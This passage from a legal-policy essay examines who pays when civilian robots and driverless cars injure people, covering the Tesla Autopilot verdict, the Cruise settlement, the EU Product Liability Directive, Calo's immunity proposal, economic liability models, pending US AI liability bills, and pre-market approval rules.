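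*Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Since Tesla's $42.6 million is 33% of the total compensation, the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so McGee was responsible for the remaining $86 million or so. Few private drivers could pay that, and the punitive award may make up the difference for the victims.

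Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies say there that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said the Tesla lacked software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber answers that none of these was standard at the time and that the braking system might have stopped cars for imaginary obstacles. It warns that firms will abandon new safety features if a jury can punish them for not adding more, which is also the main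 argument for shielding robot makers from lawsuits.

The argument about the state of the art has some force, but General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. Two of the three features were therefore feasible, if uncommon. The Chamber also writes that McGee overrode every safety feature, which goes beyond the undisputed facts. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still partly engaged but disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake.

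The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. The effect of that cap depends on whether the court triples only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the award to about $128 million, or the full $129 million of harm, which would set the limit at $387 million and leave the award untouched.

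The victims' lawyers replied in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that its marketing had misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending at that point, more than seven years after the crash.

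Few victims reach trial, as Angulo and the Benavides family did. Fortune (2025) noted before the trial that courts often dismiss crash suits against Tesla and that the company often settles the others. Settlements may compensate people fairly, but they are usually confidential, and other makers learn little from them about what a court would require.

### The Cruise settlement

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver fled.

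Cruise settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. She had a strong case about the dragging, because any human driver who knew that someone was under the car would not have moved it. It would have been harder to hold Cruise liable for the first impact, since the human driver caused it and the robotaxi had very little time to react.

The authorities punished Cruise mainly for how it reported the crash. California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. A pedestrian trying to prove her case depends on the same recordings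 but has less power than a regulator to obtain them.

### The insurer

Most countries require motor insurance, but a standard liability policy pays only when the person it covers is legally responsible. The pedestrian with the broken leg would still have to prove one of the claims above. Insurance mainly ensures that she is paid if she wins, up to the limit of the policy. But in 2019 Florida required most drivers to insure only their own medical costs and damage to other people's property, not injuries to others.

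Some countries require victims to prove much less. In Germany the registered keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes in operation, even if the keeper was not careless, and must insure against this. It therefore makes little difference to an injured pedestrian whether a human or a computer was steering. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that the government recognises as self-driving must pay an injured person directly if the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker. The two companies might argue about the software for years, but the victim would not have to wait for the result.

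These rules cover motor vehicles. Depending on the country, the owner of a garden robot or a pavement delivery robot may not have to insure it, and the owner's household or business policy may not cover an injury.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, but a correction in May 2026 made the start one day earlier, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Older products, including most robots now in use, stay under the old law.

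Suppose a car sold in Munich in 2027 breaks the pedestrian's leg. She must still prove a defect, her damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Software now counts as a product however the maker supplies it, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Liability can therefore arise from the neural network that made the car turn as well as from the brakes. When deciding whether the car was defective, a court can consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise from updates, missing safety updates or continued learning while they control the product. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this control lasts as long as the manufacturer can still supply updates.

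She also gets help with evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant records, such as the driving log. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe further presumptions:

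- The court may presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. A car that drives through a red light in clear weather would probably qualify.
- If the car is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court may presume that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both. The pedestrian must still show that what she alleges is likely.

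The maker can rebut all of these. The last one matters most for opaque software, because with it the pedestrian can win without explaining exactly what went wrong inside the network.

The Directive would also have changed how much the manufacturer owed in *Benavides*. When a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. A Munich pedestrian hit by a defective car with a distracted driver could claim all her compensation from the manufacturer, which could then seek a contribution from the driver. But German courts do not award punitive damages, so a maker there would not face anything like the $200 million awarded in *Benavides*.

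Only natural persons can claim under these rules, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This development risk defence could matter a great deal for robots that fail in ways their engineers had never seen. Member states may exclude it, and Finland plans to continue doing so.

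### Which countries are ready?

An injured person cannot rely on an EU directive against a company until the directive becomes national law. Reed Smith's survey of late summer 2026 found three countries that had completed this step. Germany has since done so with an Act published on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

| Position in late summer 2026, with Germany updated | Member states |
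|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries in the second row may have passed their laws during the autumn. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) gave a lower count in early November, listing only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but two other law firms list Lithuania as having adopted its law. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although its government said it would be on time. Courts in countries that miss the deadline must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they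 can, but this would help a victim less than a clear statute.

National versions of the Directive also differ. Finland and Sweden propose applying the presumption at a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, and Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this. German courts will be able to order suppliers, software providers and public authorities outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence. This should help a pedestrian facing several makers, but a third party's refusal to disclose does not trigger the presumption of a defect.

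The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports disagreement over the German bill at an April hearing. A representative of the chambers of commerce worried about trade secrets and higher prices. Consumer advocates wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at the Humboldt University in Berlin, saw little practical need for this, because a maker with a good defence has a strong reason to show its records early, to discourage a hopeless claim. But an injured person without those records still has to decide whether to risk the cost of suing.

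### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not help a pedestrian who wants to sue a careless operator instead of a manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for these fault-based claims. Under it, if the pedestrian had shown that the operator broke a relevant duty of care, the court could in certain conditions have presumed that this fault caused what the AI system did. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

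In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of that year and links it to European worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. Both explanations are plausible, since a proposal without enough support is easier to drop when simplifying regulation is a priority. Claims against careless users and operators still fall under 27 sets of national rules.

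Britain is moving towards the EU's position on products. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the strict liability regime. Its final report is due in late 2027.

### How many people do civilian robots injure?

No one keeps a worldwide count of injuries caused by civilian robots. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems, but its figures do not include the miles driven, and several reports may describe one crash. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also report a larger share of its crashes than a company that waits for customers to complain, so the totals cannot show whose cars are safer.

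When NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The crash in *Benavides* fits this pattern.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, studied the 56.7 million miles that the company's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the robotaxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss some minor injuries and need adjustment. Serious crashes are rare, so the second figure is much less certain. The study covers one careful operator in a few American cities, so it is not evidence about driverless cars in general.

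Factories and warehouses have a longer record of robot accidents. Larry Layne's *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths over those 26 years, while all injuries at work killed roughly 5,000 to 6,000 people a year. Most of the 41 deaths involved stationary robots, and many victims were doing maintenance. Layne searched accident descriptions for words connected with robots, so he would have missed deaths described in other terms. The period also ends before the recent spread of mobile warehouse robots.

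Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, among the severe injuries that employers reported to the federal workplace safety agency between 2015 and 2022. Many of the injuries were finger amputations. The agency's data cover only injuries that led to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay, and they leave out states that run their own safety programmes.

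### Is there a legal desert?

Those who would leave civilian robots to default legal rules often say there is no legal desert. They are right if they mean that a judge will always have some law to apply. The pedestrian with the broken leg could sue several parties in any of the countries discussed here. In *Benavides*, a jury held the maker partly responsible even though the driver admitted he wasn't looking, and it did so without any special law on Autopilot.

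But even when a rule applies, it may not make anyone pay. The clearest gap is an accident with no careless person and no defective product, such as the crash on the drag-racing street. In a state that requires fault or defect, the victim bears the loss unless her own insurance covers it. German keeper liability and the British insurance rule close this gap for cars, but they don't cover most other robots.

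Cost is another obstacle, because a case against a maker needs software experts. No lawyer working for a share of the damages will spend $300,000 on experts to recover $40,000 for a broken leg, so victims with moderate injuries may do worse than the families of people who are killed. Someone hurt by a small firm's robot may also get nothing if the firm goes bankrupt, and so may someone in Florida whose injuries are mostly the fault of an uninsured driver.

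## Should the makers of civilian robots be immune from lawsuits?

Injured people already find it hard to win lawsuits against robot makers, yet the best-known reform proposal would give some makers more protection. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) urged the US Congress to bar certain lawsuits against the makers of open robots. He had already written in a 2009 blog post, *Robotics & The Law*, that he did not want total immunity, and accepted that lawsuits often produce safety information more efficiently than government agencies do.

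### Calo's argument

Calo distinguishes closed robots from open ones. A closed robot has a set function, runs only its maker's software and does not let its owner alter it. The Roomba vacuum cleaner is his main example. An open robot has no fixed purpose, accepts software from anyone and has parts its owner can swap. Calo expects open robots to improve faster, because outsiders will invent uses the maker never thought of, as they did for personal computers. Owners of open robots can also fit a better gripper when one comes out, instead of waiting for the next model.

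But openness deprives the maker of a useful defence. Some Roomba owners reprogrammed the machine to act out Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road. If one of these Roombas had caused a crash, its maker, iRobot, could have argued that the customer misused it. The maker of an open robot can hardly plead misuse when the robot has no prescribed use, and it can't object to alterations that it invited. The cause of an accident is also harder to find. It might be the hardware, the operating system or one of several apps, and an open-source program may have hundreds of authors. Calo expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money.

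Personal computers are open too, yet people don't generally sue Microsoft when Word loses a document. American courts stopped most such claims early on, partly through the economic loss doctrine, which generally limits a buyer whose only loss is financial to the remedies in the contract. The doctrine does not apply to physical injuries, such as a leg broken by a robot.

Calo adds that many early buyers will be elderly or disabled, and that juries will sympathise with them. Investors may stay away if they cannot predict verdicts, and he thinks one or two prominent cases could push nearly every serious maker towards closed robots.

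He therefore wants to protect the makers of open robots when an injury results from how the owner chose to use the robot, non-proprietary software the owner ran, or changes the owner made to the hardware. Suppose an owner installs someone else's gardening program and the robot breaks the neighbour's fence. The neighbour could sue the owner, and perhaps the programmer, but not the robot's maker. The maker would remain liable if the robot was unmodified and running the maker's own software, or if bad platform design caused the damage. Software developers would get no immunity, because they usually know what their programs are for. Calo would reconsider these rules once personal robots became common.

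This immunity would not have helped Tesla in *Benavides*, since McGee's car was unmodified and ran Tesla's software. It would not have helped Cruise either. The most prominent accidents with civilian robots so far have involved closed machines, so they are a poor test of Calo's prediction.

Robots that take spoken orders would make his boundary harder to apply. Suppose an owner tells a robot to clear the garage, and the maker's neural network makes it throw a paint tin over the fence. The owner's choice of use points to immunity for the maker, but the maker's software caused the throw, which points to liability.

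### Aviation, guns and websites

In *The Need to Be Open*, a later article for a general audience, Calo relies on three laws that Congress passed to protect American industries from lawsuits, though the laws protect quite different things.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA) ends most claims against makers of small aircraft 18 years after delivery. Calo describes it as an immunity lasting 18 years, but makers remain liable during those years. People who were not on board, such as someone hit by a falling plane, can still sue even after 18 years. Few robots will last that long, and many of their victims will be bystanders, so a similar law would do little for robot makers.

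American production of small aircraft recovered after the Act passed, but it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to the Act. According to the industry's trade association, American makers shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978, about 930 in 1994 and about 2,800 in 2000. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, resumed after the Act passed. But output in 2000 was still less than a sixth of the 1978 level. Lawsuits had not caused the whole slump, since fuel prices and the loss of tax breaks had also hurt sales. Strong growth in the American economy in the late 1990s may also have helped the recovery.

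The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok reported in 2012 that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once it was more than 18 years old and its maker's liability ended. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer count on compensation from the maker. This gives Calo some support, because the owner of an open robot might also choose apps more carefully if nobody else would pay. But unlike a pilot, who can decide not to fly at night, a pedestrian has no say in what software a neighbour's robot runs. The planes had also already been built when their makers' liability ended, so the study cannot show how immunity would affect the design of new ones.

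The firearms law of 2005 is closer to Calo's proposal. It stops most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Calo argues that such suits threatened the industry even when they failed, because companies still had to pay for their defence. The law has exceptions, including for defective guns and for sellers who knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on the marketing exception to sue the gun maker Remington, whose insurers paid them $73 million in 2022. Calo's immunity would be broader in one respect, since it would cover lawful uses as well as criminal ones.

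In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for defamatory messages its users posted. Congress responded a year later with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website is not treated as the publisher of other people's content. Calo believes that this arguably made the modern internet possible, and he notes that American companies came to dominate it. That is plausible, but the United States also had more venture capital and a huge home market. A website carrying millions of posts a day cannot check them all, whereas a robot maker with a few hundred apps in its store probably could. Robots can also physically injure people, unlike defamatory posts.

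### What immunity would cost

The most obvious drawback of immunity is that victims may go uncompensated. Suppose an open robot running a volunteer's free program knocks over a visitor, who suffers $200,000 in losses. The program had good reviews, so the owner was not careless, and the volunteer has no money. If the maker is immune, the visitor gets nothing. Calo suggests that seeing victims go uncompensated could put people off open robots as much as lawsuits would, so he proposes insurance for owners.

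Immunity could also remove a reason to build safer platforms, because a maker can often prevent harm from other people's software. For example, a $50 device might limit the force of a robot's arm whatever program is running. Fitting it to 100,000 robots would cost $5 million. If it prevented 100 injuries averaging $100,000 each, it would save $10 million. A maker liable for those injuries would fit the device, but an immune one might not.

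Calo does not make clear whether the maker would be immune in that case. In one sentence he would allow recovery if negligent platform design "entirely" caused the damage, which would make the maker immune because the bad program also contributed. In another he would allow a suit if the victim can show that the problem was clearly related to the platform's design, and the missing device might well meet that test. The second version is easier to defend because only it keeps much of the incentive for safety.

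On safety, he replies that nobody has proved that product liability makes products safer. He cites the economists Polinsky and Shavell, who in 2010 doubted that it makes widely sold products much safer, because customers and regulators already demand safety. The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky disputed their reading of the evidence. Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right, their argument is weaker for a new kind of robot that few customers understand and few regulations cover, and weaker still when the victim is not a customer.

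The strongest objection to Calo's case is that he offers little evidence that lawsuits have held robotics back. He called his claims hypotheses and acknowledged in 2011 that no court had decided a case about physical harm by an open robot. *The Need to Be Open* also gives examples that suggest the opposite. Without immunity, iRobot had unveiled a robot that would run other companies' apps, Sony had released a developer kit for its robot dog AIBO, and Calo thought the open model was gaining momentum. Sony had earlier tried to keep AIBO closed by making a copyright claim against hobbyists, but its motive was not fear of injury suits. Since 2020, Boston Dynamics has also sold its four-legged robot Spot with tools that let customers write their own programs.

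Calo could answer that nobody can count the robots that investors declined to fund, and that the first big verdict will scare them. He warns against waiting until the industry is dying, as Congress did with small aircraft. Still, immunity immediately takes a legal claim away from injured people in exchange for an uncertain benefit. If Congress did adopt it, an expiry date and compulsory insurance would limit the harm from a mistaken decision.

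### Making the maker pay when nobody was careless

Other economists would move liability towards the maker. In *Liability for Robots*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which a careless operator pays for the harm and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

| | Operator careful | Operator careless |
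|---|---|---|
| **Victim careful** | Manufacturer pays | Operator pays |
| **Victim careless** | Victim bears the loss | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version of the rule |

The rule fills the liability gap in cases like the crash on the drag-racing street, where nobody was careless and the car worked as designed. Ordinary product liability would still cover malfunctions.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi want the rule to encourage operators and victims to take proper care, keep robot use at a sensible level, promote research into safer robots, and lead buyers to switch to the safer models. Operators and victims take care because they pay for accidents caused by their carelessness. The manufacturer does research because it pays for the remaining accidents, and it passes the expected cost on in the price. A dangerous model therefore costs more, which encourages buyers to choose a safer one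 and not to use robots where they bring little benefit.

In the model, each doubling of research spending halves the expected harm. Suppose that careful people would still suffer $20 million of harm from a robot if its maker spent $5 million on research.

| Research | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
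| $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |

Spending $10 million is best for society. If a maker owes nothing for accidents without a defect, liability gives it no reason to spend that much. Under the residual rule, the maker bears both costs, so it spends $10 million.

The rule assumes a human operator who can direct and override the robot, which hardly describes a robotaxi passenger. Without such an operator, the manufacturer would presumably pay for every accident in which the victim was careful. The rule can also leave a victim worse off when a careless operator is too poor to pay. In *Benavides*, it would have made McGee responsible for the whole loss unless the victims could also prove an ordinary defect, as they did.

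Liability rules also cannot correct everything in a market with little competition. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a single robot seller whose machines sometimes drive themselves and sometimes need a human driver. Strict liability and negligence both lead the seller and the users to take the right amount of care, but the seller may still do too much or too little research and sell the wrong number of robots. No combination of rules is always best. The seller does the ideal amount of research only when output regulation, strict liability throughout and the ability to charge each customer a different price are combined.

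### Shavell's payments to the state

In 2020, Shavell proposed a different rule for automated cars. As Guerra, Parisi and Pi describe it, liability would be strict and the damages would go to the state instead of the victim.

Suppose two automated cars collide and each suffers $20,000 of damage. If either car had stayed at home, none of the $40,000 of damage would have happened. Under ordinary strict liability, each side pays the other $20,000, so each ends up bearing only its own damage. If the payments go to the state instead, each side bears its own $20,000 and pays another $20,000. Each then faces the full $40,000 cost of having a car on the road, which gives both a better reason to avoid needless trips and make cars safer.

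Guerra, Parisi and Pi object that victims would get no compensation from the injurer and would have no reason to sue, so the rule might go unenforced. Automated cars reduce the enforcement problem, because they record their crashes and could report them to the state automatically. Victims would still need their own insurance to be compensated.

### Compulsory insurance

Calo suggests that the amount of insurance should depend on the robot's size, autonomy and use. A small entertainment robot might need almost none, while a security robot patrolling a car park would need a lot. If a household robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100,000 injury, the expected cost would be $10 a year. An insurer's paperwork could cost more than that, so it would make sense to add the cover to an ordinary household policy.

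Calo points out that open robots create a difficulty for insurers. An owner may buy cheap cover for a harmless machine and later add a dangerous tool without telling the insurer.

Even if insurance were compulsory, an ordinary liability policy would pay nothing to the visitor in the earlier example, because the owner was not careless. Legislators would also have to make owners strictly liable, as Germany does with the keepers of cars, or require insurance that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. With either change, victims would lose much less from immunity for the makers of open robots.

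### The bills of 2025 and 2026

No bill now before Congress adopts Calo's plan for robots. The current American disputes are about the developers of AI systems, although several of the proposals could also affect robots that run on those systems.

| Measure | Effect on developers | Sponsors or supporters | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Limits liability | Senator Lummis, no cosponsors | In Senate committee |
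| AI LEAD Act | Extends liability | Senators Durbin and Hawley, consumer and children's groups | In Senate committee |
| Trump America AI Act | Extends liability | Senator Blackburn | Discussion draft, released in March |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Extends liability for hacking | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Announced in October |
| FRONTIER Act | Restricts some state rules | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | In the House, Trahan is rewriting it |
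| Illinois SB 3444 | Limits liability for catastrophes | OpenAI | Proposed; Illinois enacted a different AI bill in July |
| California AB 316 | Removes a defence | Assemblymember Krell | In force since January |

The RISE Act comes closest to Calo's idea. According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, it would shield developers who meet certain conditions from liability for their systems' errors when licensed professionals use those systems in their work. Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) rejects the description "blanket immunity" and says doctors, lawyers and engineers would still have to check the systems' output. The closest robot example might be a surgical robot that gives a surgeon wrong information. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could still sue the developer. Under both the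 Act and Calo's plan, the person who decides to use the tool is responsible for it, but a surgeon normally has malpractice insurance and a robot's owner may not have any insurance.

The AI LEAD Act would instead give individuals and attorneys general a federal right to sue, even over harm that happened before the law passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the grounds on which developers would be liable as careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, is mainly about chatbots linked to the deaths of teenagers. The bill would change less for robots than for chatbots,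 because the maker of a machine that breaks someone's leg already faces product liability.

Neither bill has left committee, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Lummis and Durbin did not run for re-election, so other senators would have to sponsor new versions.

Under Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, a business that substantially modifies an AI system would take on a developer's liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If the original developer also contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either. Calo would protect the original maker in many such cases. The draft would also repeal Section 230, his preferred precedent, two years after the bill became law.

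Two proposals from October 2026 would widen liability further. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers liable if they knew or should have known that an AI agent could hack computers and failed to take reasonable precautions. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

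State legislators are split as well. According to a *Wired* report that SoylentNews excerpted, Illinois SB 3444 would protect the developers of the most expensive models even if a model contributed to 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed the bill, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. Economic theory supports his position better than the poll does, because liability is already weak for harms too large for a company to pay, and the bill would weaken it further where the danger is greatest. The safety reports might make up for some of that, but only if someone acts on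 them.

The Illinois law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July, SB 315, is a separate measure that requires developers to report on risks and undergo yearly independent audits of their safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). California's AB 316 bears more directly on robots. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the victim must still prove negligence or a defect.

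### Could Congress override state law?

In the United States, injured people mostly sue for negligence or defective products under state law. A federal law that displaced those state rules without replacing them would therefore act as an immunity, even if it didn't use the word.

Attempts to override state law have so far targeted AI regulation more than tort law, and none has produced a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists later steps, including a White House framework for legislation and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil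 liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is more limited. It would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would leave out most robot makers. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but it would preserve generally applicable law. Under that wording, the pedestrian's claim against a robot's maker should survive.

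In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. She may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so a broad federal override of state rules looks less likely than it did a year ago. The Computer & Communications Industry Association still wants one national standard because it fears that conflicting state rules will drive small companies out of some markets. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects even to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

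Senate negotiators discussed another bargain in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that developers would have a duty to take reasonable precautions, while states would lose the power to enforce some of their laws on AI risks. Under the reported plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send auditors to test the products. Injured people would benefit from this duty only if Congress also let them rely on it in court.

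## What rules must civilian robots meet before they are sold or used?

Robot gardeners must already meet general rules before they are sold, though Petit and De Cooman saw no need for special ones. A firm that sells a robot gardener in the European Union must assess its dangers, design it to meet legal safety requirements and sign a declaration that it does. Driverless cars and delivery drones must also meet rules in advance. The rules differ in what the maker or operator has to show and in whether anyone checks it before the machine is used.

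| Machine and place | Who must show what | Who checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, California | Maker shows test miles, safety evidence and ability to pay damages | State motor vehicle department |
| Any new car, United States | Maker certifies that it meets federal vehicle standards | Nobody, but the regulator can investigate later |
| Self-driving car, Great Britain | Developer shows that the car drives safely and legally by itself | Transport secretary |
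| Factory or mobile robot, EU | Maker documents the risks and how it dealt with them | Usually nobody |
| Delivery drone, EU and United States | Operator shows that its flights are safe | Aviation authority |

### Driverless cars

California updated its permit rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

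An ordinary driver would probably cover the required 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash, since American roads see roughly one for every half a million miles driven. Testing over that distance can expose a bad system, but a clean record can't show that a car is safer than a human driver. That evidence must come mostly from the safety case, which the department may ask outside experts to review.

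Some of the conditions make later lawsuits easier. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires each car to record its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The maker must also prove that it can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. This is one of Shavell's remedies for firms that lack the assets to pay full damages, but state law sets the amount at $5 million, less than Cruise reportedly paid a single pedestrian.

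The federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. NHTSA sets vehicle standards, makers certify that they meet them, and the agency investigates if it has doubts. The standards cover things like brakes, mirrors, lamps and crash protection. None yet tests how well software drives, so a car could meet them all and still hit a pedestrian. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to speed up the first performance standards for automated driving, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

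Several existing standards assume a human driver. One requires a foot control for the brakes, which is a problem for a car with no pedals. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, certified such a car in 2022 anyway. NHTSA questioned the certificate, and after about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. The agency granted it in summer 2026 for parts of eight standards, limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The agency will also issue operating authorisations that can expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*), so Zoox now has something close to a federal permit.

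Tesla has gone back to self-certification. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, so Tesla was able to start carrying passengers before the regulator had examined the basis for its certificate. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles concerned at about 1,000. Tesla answered the agency's questions by the 30 October deadline but asked it to keep the whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. The agency had not found any violation by then.

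Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test": its maker must intend it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. The government must first put a statement of safety principles into effect. Its June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving cars should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. British courts already use almost the same words to judge careless driving, so a standard applied to human drivers after an accident would become a condition for putting a self-driving car on the road.

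Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low for a machine that never gets tired. The UK government answers that the average driver falls below that standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected start of authorisation.

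### How California stopped Cruise

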